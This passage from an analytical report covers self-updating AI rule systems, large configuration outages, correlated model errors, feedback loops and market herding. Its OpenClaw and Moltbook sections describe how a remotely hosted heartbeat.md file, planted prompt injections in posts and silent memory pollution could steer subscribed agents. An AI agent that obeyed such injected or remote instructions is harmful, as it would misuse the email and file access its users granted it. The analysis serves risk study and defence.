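In one run, the system proposed ignoring matches with people whom an authority had formally designated. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, the edit fixed 287 wrongful flags and introduced 4, so g was 6.2 percentage points, with a lower bound of 5.5. It easily passed the first condition, but it would have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9 per cent) wrong by clearing designated owners who should have stayed flagged, so the gate rejected it. Later in the same run, the system proposed the check on effective stakes. That change reduced wrongful flags by 26.3 percentage points and made only 0.31 per cent of the correct answers wrong,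 so the gate admitted it.

Akhtyamov repeated the simulation 90 times and compared the gate with a simpler test, which admitted any edit that reduced the visible errors in the latest batch of 500 cases. An edit counted as harmful if it increased errors on a second set of past cases that the gate never used.

| Test for a proposed change | Proposed | Admitted | Harmful | Runs ending with over 10% of flags missed |
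|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, with past cases relabelled under the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Gate, with the old labels | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 90 |
| Fewer visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 of 90 |

Without the gate, the system could look fully repaired while it was failing. When the new rule excluded all news reports about a person as grounds for a flag, the ungated system cut wrongful flags to 2 per cent, as did the gated one. But it missed 79.7 per cent of the cases it should have flagged, against 1.8 per cent with the gate. While adapting, it also made more errors than a system that had not adapted. The simpler test worked well only when the new rule raised the ownership threshold, because loosening the screen was then the right repair.

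### Why old labels block every correct change

The gate depends on correct labels for past cases. If those labels still follow the old rule, a correct repair appears to cause errors because it clears companies that the old rule flags. In the simulation, the gate with old labels rejected every proposal, including 470 that were exactly the correct repair.

Someone therefore has to write the new rule as a program and use it to relabel the past cases before the system can adapt. Akhtyamov accepts this and describes the system as supervised in its choice of rule and autonomous only in how it meets it. But for a regulation tracker, writing the rule is the difficult part. If a model writes it and takes the date from a draft or overlooks an exception, the relabelled cases will contain the same mistake. The gate will then reject correct changes and admit wrong ones, and its records will list every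 admitted change as having passed.

### Where the gate rejected the right repair

The gate also failed in the hardest version of the simulation, in which the threshold applied to effective stakes and 70 per cent of cases had ownership chains with several layers. It rejected the exactly correct repair 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. Wrongful flags stayed at 18.1 per cent on average, compared with 2.1 per cent for a system that had the right check from the start.

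The cause was random noise. To imitate an unreliable agent, Akhtyamov reversed 2 per cent of all answers, using the same cases for every version of the check. So 2 per cent of the cases that the old check would have got wrong came out right by luck. After the correct repair, the same reversals made those answers wrong, and the gate counted them as damage. These errors exceed 0.5 per cent of the correct answers once a repair changes the result in about a fifth of all cases, so the gate is most likely to block a correct repair when the law has changed the most.

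Raising the limit from 0.5 to 1 per cent let the system recover in all ten runs. No harmful change got through at either setting, so the simulation can't show how much a higher limit weakens protection. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the noise expected in the cases that a change affects.

The result of no harmful changes is weaker than it sounds, because the cases the gate used and the cases used to check its decisions were alternate items from the same artificial stream. A change that passed on one half would nearly always pass on the other. The contrast with the other system's 309 harmful changes is more informative, since both systems drew their proposals from the same list of edits.

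Using a language model would make it harder for the gate to separate good edits from bad ones. The simulated system chose from a short list that included the right answer, but a language model can propose any text as a new instruction, including edits that work well on past cases and badly on new ones. It may also answer the same case differently from one run to the next, which would add noise and lead the gate to reject more correct repairs. Akhtyamov names a test with a language model as the next experiment.

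## Automatic updates that fail at many companies at once

When a lender's own regulation tracker gets a rule wrong, the error harms only that lender's customers. But many companies get their filters, security rules or agent instructions from a supplier that gives them all the same update. If that update is wrong, every company has the same fault at nearly the same time, however careful each has been with its own systems.

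Automatic updates at Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Google Cloud caused three large outages in 2024 and 2025, none of which involved an attacker. The outages are useful evidence about the later steps of an update loop, in which a changed setting is tested, distributed and, if it turns out to be wrong, reversed. They don't show how well a system judges what it reads, because none of them began with a news item, true or false.

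### Cloudflare's bot filter

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide what to block. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the traits it uses. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on the network to keep up with new bots. This production system changes an AI model's settings without a person approving each change, although it responds to traffic on Cloudflare's own network and not to published information.

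On 18 November 2025 the file grew too long. Cloudflare (2025) explained that day that engineers had changed the access permissions on the database that supplies the list of features. The query that builds the file requested a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, it returned a second set of columns from an underlying database along with the one set it had returned before, which filled the file with duplicates.

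The software that loads the file had reserved memory for 200 features, and it crashed when the file exceeded that number. The limit was a check of sorts, but the software wasn't designed to reject an oversized file and keep using the old one. Cloudflare's figures don't quite fit together, because it says the file normally listed about 60 features and doubled in size, which would make only about 120, well below the limit.

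The bad file spread too fast for anyone to stop. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent further outages, a configuration change reaches 90 per cent of the company's servers within seconds. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that within minutes a significant percentage of the services it tracks behind Cloudflare were returning errors.

Cloudflare was changing the database permissions gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, and a good file when it ran on a part that did not. As bad and good files went out, the whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Staff suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' servers, coincidentally went down at the same time.

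Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and engineers stopped the software from producing new files at 14:24, nearly three hours later. They then put an earlier file into the queue and restarted the affected systems. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. *Code Orange* gives the length of the main outage as two hours and ten minutes, about an hour less than the original timeline. Engineers had to stop the automatic process first because the next bad file would presumably have replaced any good one they installed by hand.

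The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's traffic software they used. The newer version returned error pages, while the older one returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. The older version's failure is more like that of a bad standing rule. The wrongful blocking might have taken much longer to notice if the newer version had not been visibly failing at the same time.

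Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because Cloudflare's login page uses one of the products that had failed. Some may have found workarounds. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected companies, including what emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them and whether anyone planned to undo them. The list doesn't show how many workarounds there were, but any that were left in place after the emergency became standing rules too.

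### CrowdStrike's threat rules

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on its customers' computers. To keep up with new attack techniques, CrowdStrike's engineers send out small files of matching rules, which change what Falcon looks for without changing the program. People write these rules, and CrowdStrike stresses that they are separate from its AI models, so the failure was in a rapid rule update rather than an AI system.

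CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. Falcon's definition of one type of rule listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for nearly five months, because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never needed the missing value.

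On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a rule for its Falcon program that required a specific match in field 21. When Falcon applied the rule, it tried to read a value beyond the end of its list. Because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

The mistake had passed several tests. The 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in field 21. A stress test used a rule designed to match any value, so it missed the problem for the same reason. The software that validates new rules checked the faulty one as if Falcon would supply 21 values.

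Four earlier rules of this type had also worked in production, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives that record as one of the reasons the company trusted the new ones. But each success had tested only the wildcard case. The operator of an update loop could make the same mistake, since a long run of good updates is little evidence that the first one to use an untried part of the system will work.

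CrowdStrike released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the rule, but it did not restart those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for the number of Windows machines running Falcon to return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

Careful customers had no good way to protect themselves. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the program, and it tested new versions on its own staff and then on early adopters before general release, but it did neither for the rule files. A customer that chose to run an older version still received the faulty rule if that version was 7.11, released in February, or later.

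CrowdStrike corrected the count and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading from it. The company now tests a specific value in every field and tests every new rule instead of only the first of each type. It also releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

### Google Cloud's blank fields

Google had a worldwide outage even though it released the faulty code gradually. The code was part of Service Control, a program that checks whether requests to Google's cloud services are within each customer's permissions and quotas. On 29 May 2025 Google began adding a new quota check, region by region. The rollout caused no problems because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, according to passages from Google's report quoted by the software developer Willison (2025).

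That policy change arrived on 12 June with some of its fields blank. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it tried to read the blank fields. Google (2025) called the cause an "invalid automated quota update". In its full report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, Google adds that the new check had neither error handling nor a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code in a few places first. Google says that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging, before customers were exposed.

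Testing a program gradually therefore gives limited protection if the data it reads can change everywhere at once. Passing every test before release likewise gives limited protection if a language model later receives an instruction or memory that nobody has tried.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. Most regions still took about two hours to recover, and the us-central1 region in Iowa took longer because its policy database became overloaded. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, monitors more than 7,000 online service providers. Its *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) reports that about 16 per cent of them had some disruption, whether minor or serious.

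### A rushed response to a real threat

Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, did start with outside information. Researchers had just disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. To catch attempts to exploit it, Cloudflare's engineers raised the limit on how much of each incoming request the company's filter inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, and released the change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

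An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool and it had no effect on customers, so they switched it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds. They used an emergency control for disabling malfunctioning rules. It had worked well in earlier incidents, but nobody had applied it to a rule of this kind, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the older traffic software for years. For 25 minutes, the bug affected customers responsible for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

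The report about React was true and the protective change was sensible. The damage came from a side task that seemed too minor to need the slower process. The case shows how urgency about a real threat can lead people to make a second, less careful change after the first. People made every decision, so it does not show how an automatic loop would react to a vulnerability report. An automatic system that sends changes it considers harmless through a faster process would depend on its own judgement of them.

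Cloudflare was already reviewing the fast system because of the November outage 17 days earlier, but had not finished. Cloudflare reported that by May 2026, configuration changes to the products that handle customer traffic went out gradually and were reversed automatically if something broke. A machine that receives a feature file it can't read now keeps the old one, or lets traffic through if there is no old one.

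These repairs suit failures that a machine can detect. A file that loads normally but makes the filter block the wrong people doesn't cause a crash. CrowdStrike's staged releases partly address this problem, since the company watches for sudden rises in false alarms as well as for crashes. A bad rule that affects few people, or only an unusual group, could still go unnoticed.

Keeping the last good setting is also safer for some systems than for others. A bot filter with a slightly old feature file loses some accuracy, but a regulation tracker that falls back on its last approved rule may apply an outdated one, as in the case of the lender whose new identity-check policy was still waiting for approval.

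### Agents that fetch new instructions on a schedule

In the three outages, suppliers sent new settings across their own systems or to their customers' computers. Some AI agents instead fetch their own instructions from a web address at regular intervals. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent continuously on a user's computer. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists the plain-text files that determine how such an agent behaves. The main one, AGENTS.md, contains operating instructions. The paper also notes that agents can change their own configuration. Users add abilities by installing skills, which in OpenClaw are text files of instructions, sometimes with scripts. A scheduler called the heartbeat regularly wakes the agent to work through a checklist.

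Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, spread as an OpenClaw skill. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Moltbook's installation file. The file has the agent add an item to its own checklist: every four hours or more, fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website "and follow it". In February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes.

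Whoever controls that address can therefore give instructions to every subscribed agent. The user approves the skill once, based on what the file contains that day, but the agent follows whatever the file contains at each later check without further approval. Because the agent is already instructed to follow heartbeat.md, an attacker who adds a line to it doesn't have to make the agent depart from its instructions, as in an ordinary prompt injection. One edit could reach most active subscribers within half an hour, and the attacker could use any access the owners had granted their agents, such as access to email or files.

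This control is limited, because a model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction and can do only what its tools allow. Willison still hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users or lose the site to an intruder. In a security review of a Moltbook skill, ClawHub, the main public collection of OpenClaw skills, also warned that an operator could change agents' behaviour by modifying the hosted documents.

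### What happened when Moltbook changed its files

Moltbook's operators changed the instructions repeatedly, so researchers could compare the agents' behaviour before and after. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 archived copies of three instruction files to identify six changes between late January and early March, and matches these with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments.

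The largest effect followed a rule on 8 February that limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. This drop is limited evidence of remote control, because the website itself may have blocked the extra actions whether or not the agents followed the rule. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the limit of three.

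A redesign of heartbeat.md around 1 March is more informative. It added the instruction "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." A website can't enforce this, so any effect must come from agents following it. Posts fell by 48 per cent, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to the new instruction, but they had only four days of data after the change and only an approximate date for it. Daily posts had also risen by 160 per cent after another change on 25 February, so part of the fall may have been the end of that surge.

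Control of the address gave Moltbook's operators a strong influence over the agents subscribed to it, but the agents still ignored much of what they read. The skill file had long encouraged them to upvote good posts, but few did. When the redesign made upvoting an explicit step in the checklist, the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum cut such posts from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the forum fell by only about five percentage points, because total posting fell too. The share later rose above its original level.

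That influence can also pass to a new owner. Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). An agent that had subscribed in January would keep following the same address after the sale, without its user installing or approving anything.

### Demonstrated and possible harm

Nobody is known to have put a malicious instruction into heartbeat.md. The nearest demonstration is in *Hacking Moltbook*, where the security company Wiz describes finding a badly configured database that gave outsiders access to the whole site. Its researchers could impersonate any agent, and they showed that they could edit posts by changing the text of a live one. An attacker could have used this access to plant prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz does not report being able to edit the instruction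 files, which would have been a more powerful attack because agents fetch those files to follow them. Moltbook closed the hole on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

Text that an agent reads during a background run can stay in its memory after the run ends. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports experiments on the 24 January version of OpenClaw, in which scheduled runs shared a session with the user's conversations. Content from a scheduled run could enter that session without the user seeing it, and the agent could later save it to long-term memory. OpenClaw's developers have since changed how the transcript handles these runs, but the researchers argue that the wider risk remains as long as scheduled runs and user conversations share a context. If so, correcting heartbeat.md would not necessarily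 remove content that an earlier version of the file had already put in an agent's memory.

Real harm has come through skills and the software OpenClaw depends on. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes seemingly harmless skills whose installation steps ran disguised scripts that downloaded malware. A Moltbook post quoted in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reported that a scan of 286 skills found one that posed as a weather tool and stole passwords and keys. The post is weak evidence by itself because it came from an agent's account, but it fits the other findings.

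Axios, a component that programs use to send web requests, is the clearest case of one supplier affecting many users. An attacker poisoned it in early 2026. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that the poisoned version reached computers running OpenClaw. A script that ran automatically after installation downloaded a program for controlling the computer remotely, with versions for Windows, Linux and macOS. The attack did not depend on deceiving a language model.

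Users can reduce this risk by setting each component to an exact version, so that new releases don't install automatically. But they then miss security fixes until someone updates the version by hand. Users can't do this with heartbeat.md, a remote instruction file, because it has no version to set. They could save a copy and have the agent follow that, but the agent would miss later changes, including useful ones such as the limit on needless posting.

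## Shared sources, similar reactions and feedback between firms

Companies can fail together even when they share no supplier. Their systems may react the same way to an item because they read the same feeds and run similar models. One firm's reaction can also become another firm's input, as when a sale lowers a price that other trading programs read.

Nearly all the research on both problems concerns trading or forecasting. Its math also applies to systems that rewrite their own rules, but no study has measured how strongly such systems at different firms affect one another.

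### The arithmetic of similar reactions

In a correlated response, many systems react the same way to the same item at about the same time. Similarity between systems makes the number fooled by a false item far less predictable, though it doesn't change the average.

Suppose that N systems read a false item and that each has a probability p of accepting it. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Each system contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share that accepts the item:

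p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)/N

If each of N = 1,000 systems has a probability p = 0.6 of accepting a false item, an average of 600 accept it, whatever the correlation r between their decisions. At r = 0, the standard deviation of the share that accept it is about 1.5 percentage points, so the number nearly always falls between 570 and 630. At r = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 35 points, so almost every system may accept one false item and hardly any may accept the next.

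Adding more correlated systems barely reduces the variance, which can't fall below rp(1 − p). At r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 36 points for ten systems and almost the same for a thousand, which vary as much as two independent systems would.

A single firm has no reason to care about r, since its own chance of accepting the item is 60 per cent whatever the value of r. The harm falls on people who rely on firms not all making the same mistake. A borrower whom one lender wrongly turns away can normally try another, but not if every lender's software has learned the same wrong rule from the same notice.

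### How alike the models' mistakes are

Measured correlations between language models are often at least as high as the 0.5 in this example. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama when they judged the outcomes of prediction markets. A majority vote of three independent models, each right 82 per cent of the time, would be right about 91 per cent of the time, but the vote of these three models was less accurate.

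Agents that share one model can react even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), groups of ten agents, mostly running Llama 3.1 8B, were all right or all wrong far more often than independent forecasters would be. Models can agree without influencing one another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that models agreed on trading signals even when the researchers asked each one separately.

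None of these figures measures how models respond to planted news, and the correlation between their responses probably depends on the news item. In their companion study, Wang and Saxena showed three models a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 99 per cent of decisions and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 90 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares, usually because the report was unconfirmed. All three had sold in response to the fake press release from 2000.

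Buying models from different companies may give less protection than it seems to. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven models trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that was explained by the gap between price and true value, then correlated what was left. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. Their variance figures imply an average correlation of just under 0.5, close to the value in the example.

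The finding about capability is less certain. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends, on which two good models should agree.

### Why agents that ignore the crowd can still move together

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena found that the same false items changed the decisions of four models from three companies, and inferred that trading agents would herd. They did not test this inference in a simulated market.

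Economists usually use "herding" in a narrower sense, to mean ignoring one's own information and copying other traders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested four language models for this by repeating an experiment previously run on 32 finance professionals in London. An asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private clue that was right 70 per cent of the time, saw the price and the earlier trades, and chose to buy, sell or do nothing.

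In one version, trading on the clue was always the best strategy. The models did so in 61 per cent of decisions and the professionals in 46 per cent. In the other version, the price responded more slowly to trades, so copying other traders was sometimes profitable. The models traded on the clue in 97 per cent of decisions in that version, and the professionals in 51 per cent. The models never followed the crowd in either version, but the difference was small because Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals did so in only about 5 or 6 per cent of decisions.

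Hansen and Lee call a decision rational when it follows the private clue, even if another choice would earn more. In the slower version, copying the crowd would have been more profitable in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, but the models never did so in those cases. In one case, a Claude model saw that earlier traders had made four purchases and one sale. It valued the asset at 70 if its clue was good and 30 if it was bad. Accounting for the earlier trades raises those values to 96 and 83, so at a price of 62 it should have bought with either clue.

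Commercial products may not show this reluctance to herd. The models herded in 47 per cent of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them when copying was worthwhile, and a trading firm would have good reason to train its agents to take such profits. The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were also less logical than the main results suggest. Their share of rational decisions fell from 99 per cent with the usual colours to 51 per cent when red stood for good news and green for bad.

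Both findings can be true because each trader in the laboratory received a separate clue. If 1,000 traders follow separate clues that are each right 70 per cent of the time, about 700 trade in the right direction, and the majority is almost never wrong. If they all follow the same clue, they are all wrong together 30 per cent of the time, even though nobody has copied anybody. Trusting its own information protects an agent from following the crowd, but not from a false headline in its feed. Hansen and Lee expect AI to make reactions to news more varied, but acknowledge that investors who use AI to interpret the news may end up with more similar signals.

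Ross and colleagues tested true and false shared information in the same simulated market. The market had one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents saw the price and an estimate of the true value, and traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the random traders.

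Every agent then saw eight comments a round, all saying that the estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, the average gap between price and true value was now five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time. All three had done so every time when the comments were neutral.

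The test was harsh because none of the comments disagreed with each other, and they told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, which made them partly instructions. Each condition had only three runs. The experiment supports the explanation that agreement becomes dangerous when the shared information is false, but a real feed with some dissent would probably do less damage.

### How many agents it takes to move a market

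In their companion study, Wang and Saxena simulated a one-hour market for a stock worth $100. They gave the simulated agents the trading habits they had recorded in the three models, including how often each model sold after a false headline (77 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and every case for the other two). Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100.

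With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline made the price fall by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. That share rose to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and 100 per cent with 300. The rise is abrupt because the other traders buy at a limited rate, so they can absorb the sales of 100 agents within a few minutes but not those of 300.

Wang and Saxena then changed one condition at a time. The table, based on a separate batch of runs, shows the share in which the headline caused such a fall.

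| Condition | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard market | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five kinds of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by other traders | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent decides at its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models hardly helped, because all three models sold on this headline. Giving the agents different instructions helped only when there were few agents. Spreading out the agents' decisions helped most, but 600 agents still caused a crash in 97 per cent of runs.

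Acting at different times should protect systems that change their own rules much less than systems that only trade. A sale's effect on the market fades once the market has absorbed it, so the effects of sales an hour apart hardly add up. A rule stays in force, so firms that adopt the same bad rule on different days will all be applying it by the end of the week.

The agent numbers are for a thinly traded stock. In markets up to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed to cause a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper, would be about 1 per cent of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026. Those accounts presumably hold many different stocks, which means far fewer would sell any one stock at once.

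### When one firm's reaction becomes another's input

Feedback gain is the share of a reaction that returns as new input and causes a further reaction. Suppose a threat report leads some firms to tighten their filters by a total amount s. Other firms' software counts the extra blocked messages as evidence of an attack and tightens by gs, which in turn causes a further tightening of g²s. If the gain g is below 1, the total response is

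s + gs + g²s + … = s/(1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the original reaction, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by 10, and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, so small differences matter a great deal close to 1. At exactly 1, every round is as large as the first and the total grows at a steady rate. Above 1, each round is larger than the one before. The formula no longer applies, and growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as a fixed limit or a person.

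The gain depends on both how many systems read each reaction and how each one responds. Wang and Saxena make this point about malicious text that agents pass to one another. If k agents read each message and each has a probability p of obeying it and passing it on, one infected agent infects kp others on average. The most resistant model in one benchmark they cite obeyed planted instructions 10.7 per cent of the time, so ten readers would bring kp above 1. This somewhat overstates the danger, because an agent may obey a message without passing it on. Halving p leaves kp unchanged if the number of readers doubles.

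A reaction can spread without corrupting any of the systems it passes through. If a deceived agent causes a price to fall, a second agent that sells because of the fall is responding correctly to a real price, and a security team that inspected the second agent would find nothing wrong with it.

When the gain g is below 1, delay doesn't change the total response, but most of it appears later. If g = 0.9 and each round takes a day, only a tenth of the total response appears on the first day, and it takes about a week to reach half. An operator who checks a new rule after one day would seriously underestimate its effect.

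Delay can also make a correction overshoot. For example, a filter might be 10 points too strict, and software might correct it each day by removing half of the error shown in the latest report. If the reports are up to date, the error shrinks to 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. If they are two days old, the software keeps loosening the filter after the error is gone, and the filter becomes 7.5 points too lenient before it starts to recover.

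### The book that cost $23.7 million

Two booksellers accidentally created a feedback loop with a gain above 1 in 2011. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly* and found two new copies on Amazon, each priced at more than a million dollars. Used copies on the same page started at $35.54.

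Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by nearly 27 per cent.

Each rule made some commercial sense. Pricing just below its rival would give profnath the cheapest new copy. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a margin. If that margin had been less than about 0.17 per cent, the product of the two multipliers would have been below 1 and the prices would have drifted down.

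The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. If the prices had started near those levels, the climb would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. The slow pace gave people plenty of time to intervene, but it also meant no single change looked like a sudden failure.

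Each program read the other seller's actual asking price, so no false information entered this loop. Each rule gives a steady price as long as the other seller's price stays fixed, so neither seller would have found the problem by testing its own program alone. Comparing the prices with those of the used copies would have revealed it immediately.

### Selling that causes more selling

In a market, agents react to each other through the price. Wang and Saxena measured this effect by having a large trader sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes, with no false news. The sale alone lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 6.7 per cent, because these agents tended to sell after a large fall once their holdings were losing money. Luna agents did not react to prices alone, so they added nothing to the fall, which corresponds to a gain of zero in the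 formula.

Stop-loss orders, a common safety measure, pushed the gain above 1. These orders automatically sell a holding once its price has fallen by a set amount. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3 per cent, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each wave of sales triggered more agents' orders.

The price also fell further when the agents made decisions more often. In a larger sell-off, it fell by 9.2 per cent without any agents, by 17.3 per cent with 400 DeepSeek agents making a decision every four minutes, and by 35.9 per cent when they did so every minute. The slower agents left the other traders more time to buy. The delay helped because someone in the market knew what the stock was worth and was ready to act on it. Firms that copy one another's security rules may have no equivalent of such a trader.

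The strength of feedback between trading agents also depends on the market, so testing the agents alone can't reveal it. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) built a simple simulated trader from decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o. The trader followed trends and copied its peers, but when each trade moved the price only moderately, extreme price changes were no more common than a bell curve predicts. Extreme changes became frequent with the same trader when each trade moved the price more.

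### Models that change what they predict

A system can also create feedback by learning from data that it has influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts a default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

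A model might score the current level of threat by predicting how many alerts security firms will publish each day. Without the model, the firms would publish 20. But they read the score and publish an extra half an alert for every point. If the developer starts with a score of 20 and retrains the model on each day's count, the score rises to 30, then 35, then 37.5, and approaches 40. This limit is 20/(1 − 0.5), the same formula as for feedback between firms.

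The prediction matches the data exactly at 40, so an accuracy test would reveal no problem, even though half of the alerts exist only because of the score. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it. A stable model is not necessarily the best one, since another score might have led to a better outcome.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a single stable point if

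ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises; γ is how sharply it curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly its slope can change. After each round of retraining, the distance to the stable point is at most εβ/γ times its previous value, so this ratio plays the same role as g. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

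The theorem covers one model and its own effect on the data. When several firms retrain on data that all of them influence, each firm can satisfy the theorem's condition while the group does not. Similarly, each bookseller's rule was harmless until it was combined with the other's.

### What financial authorities have concluded

Financial authorities were worried about AI systems acting alike before most of these simulations existed. Hansen and Lee cite the International Monetary Fund's 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, which treats herding as one of the main risks of generative AI in capital markets. They also cite the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, on the danger of many firms relying on the same models. Ross and colleagues draw on a December 2025 report by the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers to argue that firms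 with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise.

The warnings became more specific in 2026. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England said publicly in the middle of that year that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House financial services committee sent the head of the securities regulator 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by trading agents.

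These are judgements about what could happen, and there is little evidence from real markets to test them. *Unanimously Bullish* cites one study in which trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the launch of ChatGPT. Investors may have relied on the same models and made the same mistakes. But much else changed in markets after November 2022, and good shared information would also make trading more one-sided.

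Supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time, which can't show how similar its reactions are to other firms' reactions. Supervision covers even less in the United States. Ren and colleagues point out that the model risk guidance US bank regulators issued in April 2026 doesn't cover generative or agentic AI.

Ross and colleagues propose testing models together for correlated behaviour as well as individually. For regulation trackers, a supervisor could estimate r directly by sending the same ambiguous notice to test versions of many firms' systems and comparing the rules those systems write. Estimating the feedback gain would be harder, because the systems would have to read and respond to one another's output over several rounds.

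## Market crashes involving false news and automated trading

False news has moved stock market values by billions of dollars within minutes at least four times since 2008. Unlike simulations, these incidents show how a false item spreads among real readers and how long a correction takes. They are weaker evidence about AI because it is mostly unclear how much of the trading was automated.

Three of the four events were flash crashes, which are very fast falls in market prices that largely reverse within minutes or hours. The fourth was a sudden rise in prices.

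| Date | False item | Largest move | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
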